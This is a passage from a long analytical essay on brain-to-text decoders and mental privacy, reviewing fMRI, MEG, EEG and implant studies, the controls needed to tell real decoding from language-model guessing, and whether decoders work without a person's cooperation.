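None of these claims sets brain data apart from all other data. The stronger argument is that brain data may combine features that other data have only separately. People don't choose what their DNA contains, but it doesn't record passing thoughts, and messages contain only the thoughts that the writer chose to put into words. If a decoder could recover a thought that someone had never expressed and didn't want to reveal, a brain recording would expose something that neither a DNA sample nor a message could. Even then, other data would sometimes reveal nearly as much, as when a search history shows that someone has been looking up divorce lawyers.

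Other arguments for special status depend less on what anyone can decode. Hanley and colleagues say that the case for protecting neural data is stronger than for text or images, because neural data come from the body and clinics and laboratories have traditionally controlled them closely. This is compatible with coauthor Farahany's work on cognitive biometrics, since heart rate also comes from the body. People who find these reasons convincing may want special protection even for recordings that reveal very little.

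Spain's National Office of Foresight and Strategy points out that the same interface may both record brain activity and stimulate the brain. This is a good reason for strict rules on devices that stimulate, but a weaker one for giving special status to data from a headset that can only record.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would compare the sources directly. Researchers could recruit a large group of volunteers and collect EEG, heart rate, voice recordings and messages from each one. They would then use each source to predict the same facts, such as a diagnosis of depression or a plan to change jobs, and test the predictions on people whose data they had not used in training.

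The case for extra limits on brain recordings depends on how much they add to other data. Suppose an employer can use messages, voice and heart rate to identify 80% of the people who plan to leave their jobs, and adding EEG raises this to 81% with no change in false alarms. A law that restricted only the EEG headset would protect almost nobody, because the employer could do nearly as well without it. If EEG raised the figure to 95%, the case for extra limits on it would be strong.

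The experiment should also include facts that participants have deliberately kept out of their speech and writing, because the argument for giving brain data special status is strongest for such facts. The researchers would need a safe way to check the answers, perhaps by giving each participant an invented secret to conceal. If a decoder could recover the secret from brain data when it could not be inferred from the other sources, that would support special protection for brain data, especially if the decoder worked without the participant's cooperation.

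To test the claim about future discoveries, researchers could run current software on brain recordings from ten or twenty years ago and see whether it reveals facts about the participants that the software of the time could not. They should do the same with old voice recordings and messages, because language models may have made those more revealing too.

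## What brain decoders can recover: speech, images, thoughts and intentions

The best argument for giving brain data special protection concerns thoughts people have never expressed. Most decoding experiments study something easier to check, such as stories researchers play, pictures they show or sentences they ask volunteers to type. Decoders have become very accurate at one medically valuable task, turning a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text. On other tasks, results range from good general descriptions to scores only slightly better than guessing.

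### Stories people hear

Until a few years ago, decoders that worked from outside the skull could only identify letters, words or phrases from a small set. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes the fMRI decoder that Rainey criticises, which produced continuous text. The main results come from three volunteers, who listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, according to Scimex's *Mind-reading device can tell the story you're imagining*.

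Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system and describe it in *The Capacity of Thought*. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, converts each phrase into numbers that reflect its meaning in context. A regression model learns how those numbers relate to the blood response over the following seconds in the 10,000 most informative cubes of brain tissue. The decoder uses beam search to find text whose predicted brain response matches a new scan.

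The decoder's output is poor when judged word by word. In notes on the work, the software researcher Andy Matuschak gives word error rates of 92% to 94% but calls them misleading for this kind of decoder. The decoder scored 0.23 to 0.25 out of 1 on BLEU-1, a measure of shared words. That score is also hard to interpret, since any two passages of English share words such as "the" and "was".

The decoded text gives a better idea of what the system recovers. When a woman in the test story said that she had no driver's licence, one participant's decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Another participant's decoder produced a sentence about getting a licence, and the third's produced one about someone asking a friend to drive.

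Details came out much worse. The stranger asks for a cigarette, but in one decoded version someone offers beer, and in the other two someone asks for money. The stranger washes dogs for a living and hopes to become a vet, while the three versions mention a PhD, electrical work and a teaching job. None of them contains the word "cigarette" in the first six and a half minutes, although much of the story is about cigarettes.

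Someone reading this output could tell that the participant was hearing about a request, or about study and work, but would get most of the facts wrong. Such output could still be intrusive if the topic were private, such as an illness, but it would be useless for establishing specific facts, such as what a suspect did with a bag.

The same decoders produced related text when participants told stories silently and when they watched films without sound, so the decoders were picking up more than the sound of speech. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that each decoder worked only for the person whose scans had trained it, and that participants could resist it.

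Better language models have improved this method only slightly. Suvakovic and colleagues used 50% more voxels (small cubes of brain) and had the larger GPT-2 propose the words, which raised the average BLEU-1 score from 0.181 to 0.195 on three other stories. Their second system, built around a newer language model, did just as well with blank input as with real scans. MEG is fast enough to attempt individual words, but d'Ascoli and colleagues picked the right word from a vocabulary of 50 only 20% of the time, compared with 2% by guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the timing of the words.

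### Videos and photographs

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, decoded what people saw. Six Japanese volunteers watched video clips in an fMRI scanner. For each person, Horikawa trained a linear model to predict, from brain activity, a language model's numerical representation of the clip's written caption. To describe a new clip, the program started with a meaningless placeholder. A second language model suggested words to add or substitute, and the program kept the versions whose representations were closest to the one predicted from brain activity. It repeated this 100 times.

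Horikawa scored each description by comparing it with 100 captions, only one of which belonged to the right clip. For all six people, the right caption was the best match about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Horikawa averaged five brain recordings for each test clip to reduce noise, so a single viewing would probably give worse results.

The descriptions also captured relationships between the things in a scene, such as whether a bird is eating a snake or the reverse. Horikawa tested this by shuffling the words in the finished descriptions, which made it harder to identify the clip from them. The original descriptions also matched the decoded brain data better than almost any shuffled version.

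The volunteers then recalled the clips, and decoders trained only on brain activity from viewing produced descriptions of these memories too. The descriptions of viewed clips remained accurate when Horikawa left out activity from the brain's language network, so a decoder may not need its user to put a thought into words first. That could help people with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage, but it also means that people may not be able to keep a memory private just by never describing it.

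However, the participants recalled these clips on request. Horikawa knew which clip each person was recalling and again averaged five attempts. Horikawa writes on the project's website, also called *Mind Captioning* (2025), that the method would need further testing on spontaneous images such as dreams or mind-wandering.

*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (Bosch, Anthes and colleagues, 2025) describes CorText, a system that lets a researcher ask questions about a brain scan. CorText converts the activity of each brain region into the numerical format used by Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, and gives it to the model along with the question. The researchers trained a separate version for each of four people who had viewed a large collection of photographs in a high-field fMRI scanner.

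When the researchers asked CorText for a caption, its most common score for the first participant was 0.81 on a scale of similarity to human captions. Captions that different people wrote for the same photograph averaged 0.87. A version trained on shuffled brain data scored 0.46, so 0.81 does not mean 81% of the captions were correct. CorText often confused similar scenes, such as surfing and skateboarding, but it also beat its controls on more detailed questions, including how many objects a picture contained and where they were.

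In another test, the researchers removed all the pictures of zebras from the training data. When CorText was then asked to describe what a person had seen while looking at a zebra, it wrote about a horse or a giraffe. But when the researchers asked whether the person had been looking at a zebra, a surfer or an aeroplane, it chose the zebra in every trial where it gave a valid answer. When they repeated the test with aeroplanes left out of training instead, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A decoder can look much more capable when the questioner supplies the right answer as one of a few options.

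CorText also makes consent harder, because a volunteer who agrees to have a scan captioned cannot foresee every question someone might later ask about it. So far, though, all the questions have been about photographs that volunteers saw on a screen, not about what they thought of them.

### Words people type or try to say

Brain2Qwerty, a decoder from Meta, recovers sentences as people type them. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the first version on 35 healthy volunteers, 20 with MEG and 20 with EEG, including five who did both. The volunteers read each Spanish sentence one word at a time, held it briefly in memory, then typed it without seeing what they had typed. The MEG recordings covered about 5,000 sentences.

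The average character error rate was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. (The version that *Nature Neuroscience* published in 2026 gives 29% and 65%.) With MEG, the best participant had an error rate of 19% and the worst 45%. Chance accuracy for a single key was 14%, so even the EEG decoder did better than guessing, but its output rarely made sense.

Brain2Qwerty mainly decodes finger movements. When it got a letter wrong, the letter it produced tended to be next to the correct one on the keyboard. When one participant mistyped "el beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks") as "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", the program's language model corrected the spelling. The program works only after the sentence is finished, and it requires the timing of each keypress, so someone who is completely paralysed could not use it in this form.

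Implants that decode attempted speech are far ahead of other brain decoders. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS who received four microelectrode arrays in his speech motor cortex in 2023. With half an hour of training data, the system decoded his attempted speech with 99.6% word accuracy from a vocabulary of 50 words. The next day, after another 1.4 hours of training data, it reached 90.2% accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

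In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed the same man for nearly two years. His carers connected the equipment each day, and he used it without researchers present for more than 3,800 hours. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. His previous methods, an expert interpreter and a head-controlled mouse, had given him six to seven. He talked to family and friends, wrote emails and kept a full-time job.

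When he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In daily use he rated each sentence himself and counted even "cat" for "cats" as a mistake.

| His rating in daily use | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | About 8% |

A sentence as strange as "very decision because you will see so many jokes" could count as "mostly correct". The man knew what he had meant, but a stranger would not be able to tell from reading that sentence.

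Decoding was less accurate in daily conversation than in the prompted tests, partly because of how he spoke. He gradually stopped making sounds and only moved his face, which was faster and less tiring. In tests, this "silent speech" reached 96.5% word accuracy. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors fell at random, about 68% (0.965<sup>10.7</sup>) should have been decoded perfectly. He rated only 53% as correct as first decoded. Fatigue, topic and his habit of running several sentences together probably explain part of the difference, and he used less accurate decoders for much of the period.

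Other teams are reporting similar progress. Paradromics, a neurotechnology company, announced in September 2026 that the first user of its implant had chosen her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. In October, Elon Musk's company Neuralink reported that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute with a word error rate of 5.8% in the first week of use. The Chinese commentary *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) describes this as attempted speech and compares it with a Stanford implant that had an error rate of 23.8% in 2023, also with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

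凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Neuralink did not describe the test. If the participant was repeating set sentences, the home-use results suggest that he will see more errors in conversation.

All these implant users were trying to communicate. Even "silent speech" in Card and colleagues' study meant trying to move the face and mouth, which produces strong signals in the motor cortex. The results show that a cooperative person can speak through an implant, but not that the implant could transcribe what that person thinks without trying to speak.

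### Words people imagine

Imagined words are much harder to decode from outside the skull. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* analysed data from 13 trained musicians who heard and imagined two poems. Each poem lasted 27 seconds, and each person imagined both poems ten times, producing nine minutes of imagined speech.

The researchers used other participants' brain recordings to learn how activity while imagining a poem differs from activity while hearing it. They then used this difference to convert a new person's recording of imagining a poem into an estimate of the recording they would have produced while hearing it, and decoded that estimate.

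| MEG recording | Right word is the first choice | Right word is in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Heard poem | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Heard poem, shuffled control | 4.1% | 18.4% |
| Imagined poem | 7.1% | 31.1% |
| Imagined poem, shuffled control | 3.9% | 18.7% |

These scores come from the brain decoder before GPT-2 ranks the words. They are clearly above the controls, even though the decoder had no training data from the person it was tested on. But it was trained on other people's recordings of the same two poems, could choose only words from those poems, and was given the start and end times of each word. The experiment shows that MEG can detect a trace of imagined words, but it gives little reason to expect readable text from someone thinking about something other than the poems.

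Implants pick up inner speech better, and a Stanford team has used them to decode sentences that people silently rehearsed on cue. In September 2026, Neuralink released a publicity video of a man using its implant to tell his partner "I love you". The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) reports that he started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed it.

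Press reports disagree about which ALS patient spoke using Neuralink's implant. The News International names Kenneth Shock, while *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) names Terry, the third participant in Neuralink's VOICE trial. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) dates a demonstration by Shock to March, so there may have been two demonstrations.

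A company video of one short phrase cannot establish how accurate the system is. It does not show how many attempts failed or whether the program was choosing from a short list. It also does not show whether the man only imagined the words or tried to say them without moving. To answer these questions, Neuralink would need to publish error rates for sentences it had not chosen in advance and evidence that the participant was not attempting to speak. The confirmation step is worth keeping in any case because it lets the user stop a wrong sentence before anyone hears it.

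### Intentions

In 2007, the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues published the experiment on hidden arithmetic that Ienca and Andorno cite. The participants had decided whether to add or subtract but had not yet done the calculation, so they had a real intention, though a very simple one.

Researchers can now decode some intended actions well enough for people to control computers with them. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual*, a participant with ALS controlled computer applications with six spoken commands, using electrodes on the surface of the brain. Median accuracy was 90.59% over three months without retraining, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Because the participant decided when to give each command, the program had to detect each command as well as identify it. The man in Card and colleagues' study also moved a cursor by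 imagining movements of his right hand.

Both systems decode the attempted or imagined movement itself, but some implants decode the earlier planning stage. In 2015 researchers at the California Institute of Technology reported placing electrodes in a paralysed man's posterior parietal cortex, which helps plan movements, and decoding which target he meant to reach for. That is an intention in the ordinary sense, but the choice was limited to a few places on a screen.

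A decoder trained on a fixed set of intentions cannot recover an open-ended plan. Haynes's decoder was trained to distinguish "add" from "subtract", and would have assigned one of those labels to a participant who had decided to multiply or to leave the experiment. Similarly, an employer's decoder trained on "will resign" and "will stay" would assign one of those labels to a worker who planned to ask for a transfer in the spring, but only if her manager left.

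Training data are also a problem. A volunteer can decide to add or subtract hundreds of times in an afternoon, and the researchers learn which one they chose each time. Few people plan to resign from a job more than a handful of times in their lives, so researchers would have to combine recordings from many people whose plans and reasons differ.

### Spontaneous thought

No study has yet shown that a decoder can turn spontaneous, uncued thought into accurate text. The main experiments avoid the problem in different ways.

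| Experiment | Who chose the content | What researchers could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (Tang and colleagues) | Researchers | The story's transcript |
| Recalled videos (Horikawa) | Researchers | Captions of the videos |
| Typing (Lévy and colleagues) | Researchers | The sentence on the screen |
| Imagined poems (*Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*) | Researchers | The poems |
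| Hidden arithmetic (Haynes and colleagues) | The participant, from two options | The participant's answer to the sum |
| Speech at home (Card and colleagues) | The user, freely | The user's own ratings |

Only the man with the home implant could freely choose what to say, and he was deliberately trying to say it. Dream research comes closer to spontaneous thought, because nobody tells a sleeper what to dream. *The Autonomous Mind* cites earlier work by Horikawa and colleagues that used brain activity to predict which objects people had dreamt of. But identifying an object such as a car reveals far less than a sentence about what happened to it. The Stanford team also detected signs of silent counting without asking participants to use inner speech, though counting is much simpler than free thought.

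A convincing experiment would have to decode thoughts that people had not been asked to have. Volunteers with implants, or in a scanner, could let their minds wander until a tone sounded at an unpredictable moment. They would immediately write down what they had been thinking, without seeing the decoder's output. Researchers would fix the decoder's settings in advance and use it to produce text from brain activity recorded in the seconds before the tone, without giving it the volunteers' accounts.

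Judges would then try to match each decoded text with the right report from a list of 20, all by the same volunteer. If the list mixed volunteers, a language model might succeed just by learning that one often worries about money and another thinks about football. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, or an average of two correct matches in 40 trials. The researchers should repeat the test with noise in place of the recordings, and with recordings from the wrong moments, to check that correct matches depend on brain activity from just before the tone.

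Successful matching would show that the decoder had recovered something, but the text could still be as unreliable as the story in which cigarettes became beer. To call it accurate, judges would also have to count the statements in each decoded text that agreed with the volunteer's report, the statements that contradicted it, and the important points that were missing. The decoder should also be able to produce no text, because people sometimes aren't thinking in words when the tone sounds.

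Volunteers' reports of their thoughts would contain mistakes, since people forget passing thoughts within seconds and tidy them up as they write. Researchers could estimate how accurate the reports are by sometimes telling volunteers what to think about and checking how well they reported it. If those reports were often wrong, researchers could not tell which was wrong when a decoder's output differed from a volunteer's report.

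## How much of the decoded text comes from the language model

A decoder that contains a language model can produce readable sentences even when the brain recording contributes nothing to them. Researchers can check for this with a blind control, in which they score the decoder on noise or blank input. When several teams ran such tests on published systems, some decoders did as well without brain data as with it, while others did much worse, as a working decoder should.

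Fluent output is weak evidence of decoding because a language model learns to write from its training text and can produce fluent sentences even when the recording is useless. When a decoder without a language model fails, it tends to print strings of wrong letters, which anyone can recognise as a failure.

The scores used to evaluate decoders can also mislead. Many studies use BLEU-1, which counts shared words, including common ones like "the" and "was". *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three EEG decoders by their BLEU-1 scores against the original sentences. The highest score, 11.9 out of 100, went to an older model that produced the same sentence for every recording.

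### Supplying the right words

Much of the early research on turning EEG into text relied on a practice called teacher forcing. A language model writes one word at a time and bases each word on the ones before it. During training, engineers normally give it the correct earlier words in place of its own guesses, so that one mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the sentence.

Researchers create a problem when they keep correcting the model's guesses during testing. The program replaces each guess with the correct word before the model predicts the next one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model given "The US president" may well produce "Washington" without any brain data. Nobody could supply the correct words for a paralysed user, since finding those words is the decoder's job.

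DeWave, also known as BrainGPT, is the best-known system whose results depended on teacher forcing. Publicity described it as turning thoughts into text, but its EEG data came from volunteers reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. Duan, Zhou and colleagues disclose in notes to the results in *DeWave* that they kept teacher forcing for a fair comparison with earlier systems.

Their first example shows the effect on the output. In the true sentence, a man attends "the University of Texas at Austin" and graduates "Phi Beta Kappa". DeWave printed "the University of California at Austin" and "in Beta Kappa". After the model wrote "California", the test replaced it with "Texas", which made "Austin" easy to predict. Without that replacement, the model would have been more likely to continue with "at Berkeley". The test also supplied "Phi" before the model wrote "Beta Kappa".

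In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the decoded text depended on the EEG. The colleagues included Duan, DeWave's first author. They used DeWave's baseline, an earlier model that writes text with the language model BART. They trained one copy on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each on both.

| Training input | Test input | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing | BLEU-1 without |
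|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Random numbers | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Random numbers | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, while replacing the EEG with random numbers made almost no difference. A copy of the model that never received brain data scored slightly higher than the one that did. Jo and colleagues found similar results with two other language models, where scores with real EEG were about a point higher than with random numbers in some comparisons and lower in others.

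The decoded sentences show the language model's influence more clearly than the scores do. One volunteer read that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous. Without teacher forcing, the EEG-trained model produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Many of its other outputs also began with "He was", presumably because the training data included so many Wikipedia biographies.

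The journal article *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) extends the criticism, finding that many EEG-to-text models perform at least as well on noise as on EEG. These results undermine the published claims, but they don't prove that EEG contains no information about language. The models may have failed to extract it, or the data may have been too poor.

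### What EEG still offers

In 2026, three teams tested whether better data or better designs would help. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues first repeated the noise test on eight models with the same reading data and found no statistically detectable difference between EEG and noise for any of them. Without teacher forcing, DeWave scored 14.4 on both.

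The researchers thought the data were part of the problem. A person's EEG changes from day to day as attention drifts and electrodes shift, and participants in the reading experiments had not been asked to read the same sentence again in a later session. So the researchers recorded people silently recalling sentences they had just read, with each sentence repeated four or 16 times over several days. Instead of having the models produce text, they measured how closely each model's numerical output correlated with the meaning of the sentence. On this measure, DeWave scored 15.2% when given EEG and 5.9% when given noise.

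This is evidence of a signal, but a correlation of 15% falls far short of a readable sentence. Because sentences were repeated, a model's test sentences could also have appeared in its training data. When the researchers compared the recordings directly, the similarity between two recordings depended far more on the person and the day than on the sentence, which had only a small effect.

Wang and colleagues instead designed a system, SemKey, that first estimates general features of the sentence from the EEG, such as its topic and length, and then makes the language model use the EEG for every word. When they fed it noise, it produced gibberish, whereas GLIM, an earlier decoder that also works without teacher forcing, produced fluent sentences. Gibberish is better because it shows the user that something has gone wrong.

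With real EEG, SemKey's output matched the true sentence better than all 23 alternatives 16.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing. Part of that accuracy may come from recognising the type of text. SemKey could tell film reviews from biographies 84% of the time, and if the two were equally common, identifying the type alone would give about a one in 12 chance of picking the right sentence. SemKey recovered only 2.7% of the nouns, verbs and other content words, so a reader would learn almost nothing specific from its sentences.

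A third approach needs less information from the EEG. In *Brain-CLIPLM*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the EEG to pick a few keywords from a list of 100, and a language model then builds a sentence around them. They justify this by calculating how much information each task requires. Choosing one word from 100 takes log<sub>2</sub>(100), or about 6.6 bits, so five keywords take 33 bits. A 20-word sentence from the same vocabulary takes 133 bits, and real sentences draw on a much larger vocabulary.

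Brain-CLIPLM put the right sentence among its top five candidates 67.6% of the time, and control tests indicated that the EEG had contributed. But it chose from a fixed pool of sentences, so this result does not show that it could recover a new one. Keywords also leave much of a sentence's meaning undetermined. "Patient", "doctor" and "refuse" could describe a patient who refuses treatment or a doctor who refuses to provide it, and the language model would have to pick one.

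### A blank scan

The fMRI decoder that Suvakovic and colleagues built around Meta's Llama 3.2 failed in a similar way. They left the language model unchanged and trained new layers to feed brain scans into it. For each two-second scan, the system had to predict one word from the scan and a few preceding words.

In one test, the system scored about the same with all the scan values set to zero as it did with the real ones. It had to rank the correct next word against 99 wrong ones. It put the correct word first 42.86% of the time with the real values and about 43% of the time with zeros, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. Horikawa's score for identifying videos from the same number of options was not much higher.

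The right baseline was therefore the language model's performance without the scans, not 1%. Compared with that, the scans brought no improvement, and Suvakovic and colleagues report that adding the scans made performance slightly worse. The test may have been small, since 15 out of 35 is 42.86%. A test of that size could miss a small benefit from the scans but would be very unlikely to miss a large one.

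Training can produce this result without anyone intending it. It adjusts the system in whatever way reduces errors, and the preceding words predict the next word much more reliably than a noisy scan does. The researchers expected this problem and hid half the words in the prompts during training, but that wasn't enough. A more capable language model can make the problem worse, because it predicts more from the text alone.

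### Word length as a clue

Decoded words that don't come from the brain can come from information leaked by the experiment, as well as from the language model. Jayalath and Parker Jones found such a leak when they examined the MEG decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues.

That decoder takes three seconds of MEG data from the start of each word that a listener hears. People say several words in three seconds, so the windows for neighbouring words overlap. In the recordings that Jayalath and Parker Jones used, neighbouring windows shared 91% of their data on average. The decoder's neural network processes all the windows in a sentence together, so it can match the shared data in two neighbouring windows and work out the time between the starts of the two words. That time is close to the length of the first word. Knowing the length lets the network rule out many words without decoding any brain activity,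 since "the" is usually much shorter than "yesterday".

To measure the effect, Jayalath and Parker Jones trained versions of the decoder on MEG recordings of one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech. The decoder had to choose among the 50 most frequent words, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. In some versions, they replaced the recordings with an artificial signal unrelated to the brain.

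| What the network received | Correct words |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Artificial signal without overlaps | 5.8% |
| Real MEG, each word separately | 9.5% |

The artificial signal did almost as well as the real recordings, and the timing alone did slightly better than either. The pattern held for 32 other listeners and in two other sets of recordings. Timing may also explain part of the original results. Of the nine datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues analysed, decoding whole sentences together failed to help only in the two that showed every word on a screen for the same amount of time.

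Jayalath and Parker Jones gave their artificial signal recognisable bumps because featureless noise contains little that a network can match from one window to the next, so it might not have exposed this problem. A blind control therefore has to remove the brain activity while keeping everything else about the input.

The 9.5% in the last row of the table is well above guessing, so MEG does carry some information about individual words. The researchers corrected the problem by making the network decode every word separately. This lowers the score on this test, but the predictions now come from brain activity and combine much better with repeated recordings and a language model.

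The patient-care results described earlier come from this corrected method. With the same recordings and language model, its word error rate was 36.6%, compared with 79.4% for the original method. Even with one recording per word, the corrected method did better than the original, at 65.6%. It still requires the start time of each word, and it has only been tried on words that people heard.

### What each part contributes

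The same experiment shows why nobody can give a single percentage for the language model's share of the text. The brain decoder alone got about three words in four wrong, and adding the language model halved the errors. But the language model without brain data had an error rate of 73.8%, no better than the brain decoder's. The combination did better than either because each ruled out words that the other did not. The brain data helped most with verbs, while the language model helped a great deal with small grammatical words. This matters for privacy because a verb usually reveals more about a person than "the" or "to".

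Two further controls show that the system used the correct brain data. When the researchers replaced the recordings with noise, the error rate rose to 97.1%. When they kept the brain decoder's real outputs but assigned them to the wrong words, the error rate was 88.3%. Both error rates are higher than the language model's alone, because the misleading input led it to produce less plausible sentences.

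The language model's unaided score also depends on how predictable the test sentences are. It got 73.8% of the words wrong in short care requests, but 91.8% in a second set with a wider range of questions and remarks. If a decoder does well on a few stock phrases, much of its success may therefore come from the language model. A decoder that correctly transcribes unexpected sentences must be getting information from another source.

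Brain2Qwerty version 2 does better on this count. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine volunteers with MEG for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The task was much the same as for the first version, except that the volunteers heard each sentence instead of reading it. The new decoder doesn't need the time of each keypress, so it can't use keystroke timing to work out the text. Even in the first version, timing explained little of the decoder's success. When Jayalath and Parker Jones gave that version an artificial signal, it identified 6.8% of characters correctly, compared with 34.9% from real MEG.

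The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives the new version's results with and without a language model.

| System | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brain decoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| With a simple statistical language model | 43% | 26% |
| With a fine-tuned large language model | 39% | 31% |

The brain decoder gets close to half the words right by itself, so most of the system's success comes from the recording. Some of the improvement in the last row may also come from the recording, because the large language model receives estimates of word meanings from the MEG data as well as the decoded letters (Madishetty, 2026, *Myovox*). When the researchers gave it only the letters, the word error rate fell by about six percentage points instead of 16.

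Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 61% word accuracy, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% figure appears to come from the fMRI story decoder, which is designed to recover only the gist, so it is a poor comparison for a system that decodes typing.

The large language model reduced word errors but increased character errors. If the brain decoder outputs "gardem" for "garden", it gets one word and one character wrong. A language model that corrects the word removes both errors. If it substitutes "doctor" instead, the word is still wrong, and so are all six characters. A model can therefore correct many words that were nearly right and still raise the character error rate, because the words it gets wrong have many more wrong characters.

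One volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Both sentences have seven words, with "not" in third place, so a trace of the original may have survived, but the meaning was lost. This example comes from the participant with the worst results, and the best participant's word error rate was only 22%. Still, a reader could not tell from the decoded sentence alone that it was wrong. The simple statistical model stays closer to the decoded letters, so its errors are easier to recognise.

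### Controls for a claim of decoding

These cases suggest what researchers should report before they claim to have decoded text from the brain:

1. The decoder's score when it writes from its own earlier words, without teacher forcing.
2. Its score on noise or an artificial signal that keeps the length, timing and overlaps of the real input. Researchers should also train a copy on such input, as Jo and colleagues did, to see what it can learn from the text alone.
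3. Its score when they match real recordings with the wrong text. *Brain-to-text*, a 2015 study of implanted electrodes, did this by shifting the training recordings against their labels. The recordings kept the typical properties of brain activity but no longer corresponded to the right sounds.
4. The scores of the language model alone and the brain decoder alone, with the same vocabulary, instructions and information about sentence length.
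5. Its score on new text. Yang and colleagues point out that some ways of dividing the data let the same sentence appear in both training and testing, and that holding back a whole story is stricter.
6. The number of correct sentences that the language model wrote although the signal decoder had never proposed them. Madishetty ran this check on a decoder for facial muscle signals and found none. A high number would suggest that the model was reciting sentences from its training.
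7. A measure of meaning, such as the share of content words recovered or how often the output can identify the true sentence in a list.

The *Brain-to-text* study shows that researchers knew how to measure the language model's contribution years before the EEG results that Jo and colleagues questioned. Most of these checks need no new recordings. The fourth check is difficult to run on jointly trained systems such as BIT, so the noise and mismatch tests matter more for them.

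When a decoder passes the tests, the result applies only to the task and version that researchers tested. A company that replaces the language model or changes the model's instructions should run the tests again, because either change can alter how much the decoded text depends on brain activity.

### Exposed thoughts and invented words

A decoder that performs as well on noise as on brain recordings reveals nothing about the person wearing the sensor. Its output doesn't threaten mental privacy, although the stored recording may still be sensitive. But the decoder is dangerous because the language model invents every sentence the decoder attributes to that person.

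A decoder that uses the brain signal can expose a person and misrepresent them in the same sentence. Suppose an employer records the brain activity of a worker who is thinking about a medical appointment. The recording supports "I have to see the doctor", and the language model adds "about my drinking" because the phrase is common in its training text. The first half reveals something private, and its accuracy makes the false second half easier to believe.

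As with the psychiatric patient described earlier, the two harms call for different safeguards. Consent, encryption and strict limits on access help keep real thoughts from outsiders, but they don't change what the program prints. If a care-home resident agreed to use a perfectly secure decoder and tried to say that cars were not allowed on a road, the staff could still read that a woman had fallen down the stairs. They might look for an injured resident or ask who had pushed her.

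Blind controls, visible confidence scores and a chance to correct each sentence reduce the risk of false attribution, but they don't keep real thoughts private, and a more accurate decoder exposes more of those thoughts. Jayalath and Parker Jones write that practical systems should decode only signals that users provide deliberately and with informed consent.

How much the language model should contribute depends on who will read the text and whether the user can correct it. A paralysed man talking to his family may gladly let the model guess more if that reduces errors, because he can reject a wrong sentence, though it remains a question whether he is the author of the sentences he accepts. A police officer reading a suspect's decoded words has no such safeguard, and would at least need to compare them with the decoder's output without a language model and with the text the language model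 generates without the suspect's brain data.

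## Whether people can keep a decoder out: cooperation, leakage and coercion

Researchers who build decoders often reassure the public that the technology doesn't work on unwilling people. They say a decoder needs a person's help both to learn the patterns of her brain and to decode anything afterward. Later work by some of the same researchers has weakened the claim about learning. The claim about decoding has held up so far, but only in tests where volunteers knew when the scanner was recording them.

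### Thinking about animals

Most of the evidence comes from the fMRI story decoder that Tang and colleagues published in 2023. Participants listened to a story in the scanner while silently naming and imagining animals or telling themselves a different story. Doctrow reports that the decoder could not reproduce the story they were hearing. Alexander Huth, the senior researcher, said in Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* that when participants told another story, the decoder "just kind of fell apart entirely".

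An earlier summary of the work, *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2022), helps explain why this succeeds. Participants heard a recording of more than one speaker and were asked to attend to a different speaker on each repeat. The decoder reconstructed the words of whichever speaker they were following. Because it depends on what a person takes in, it has little to decode when that person stops paying attention.

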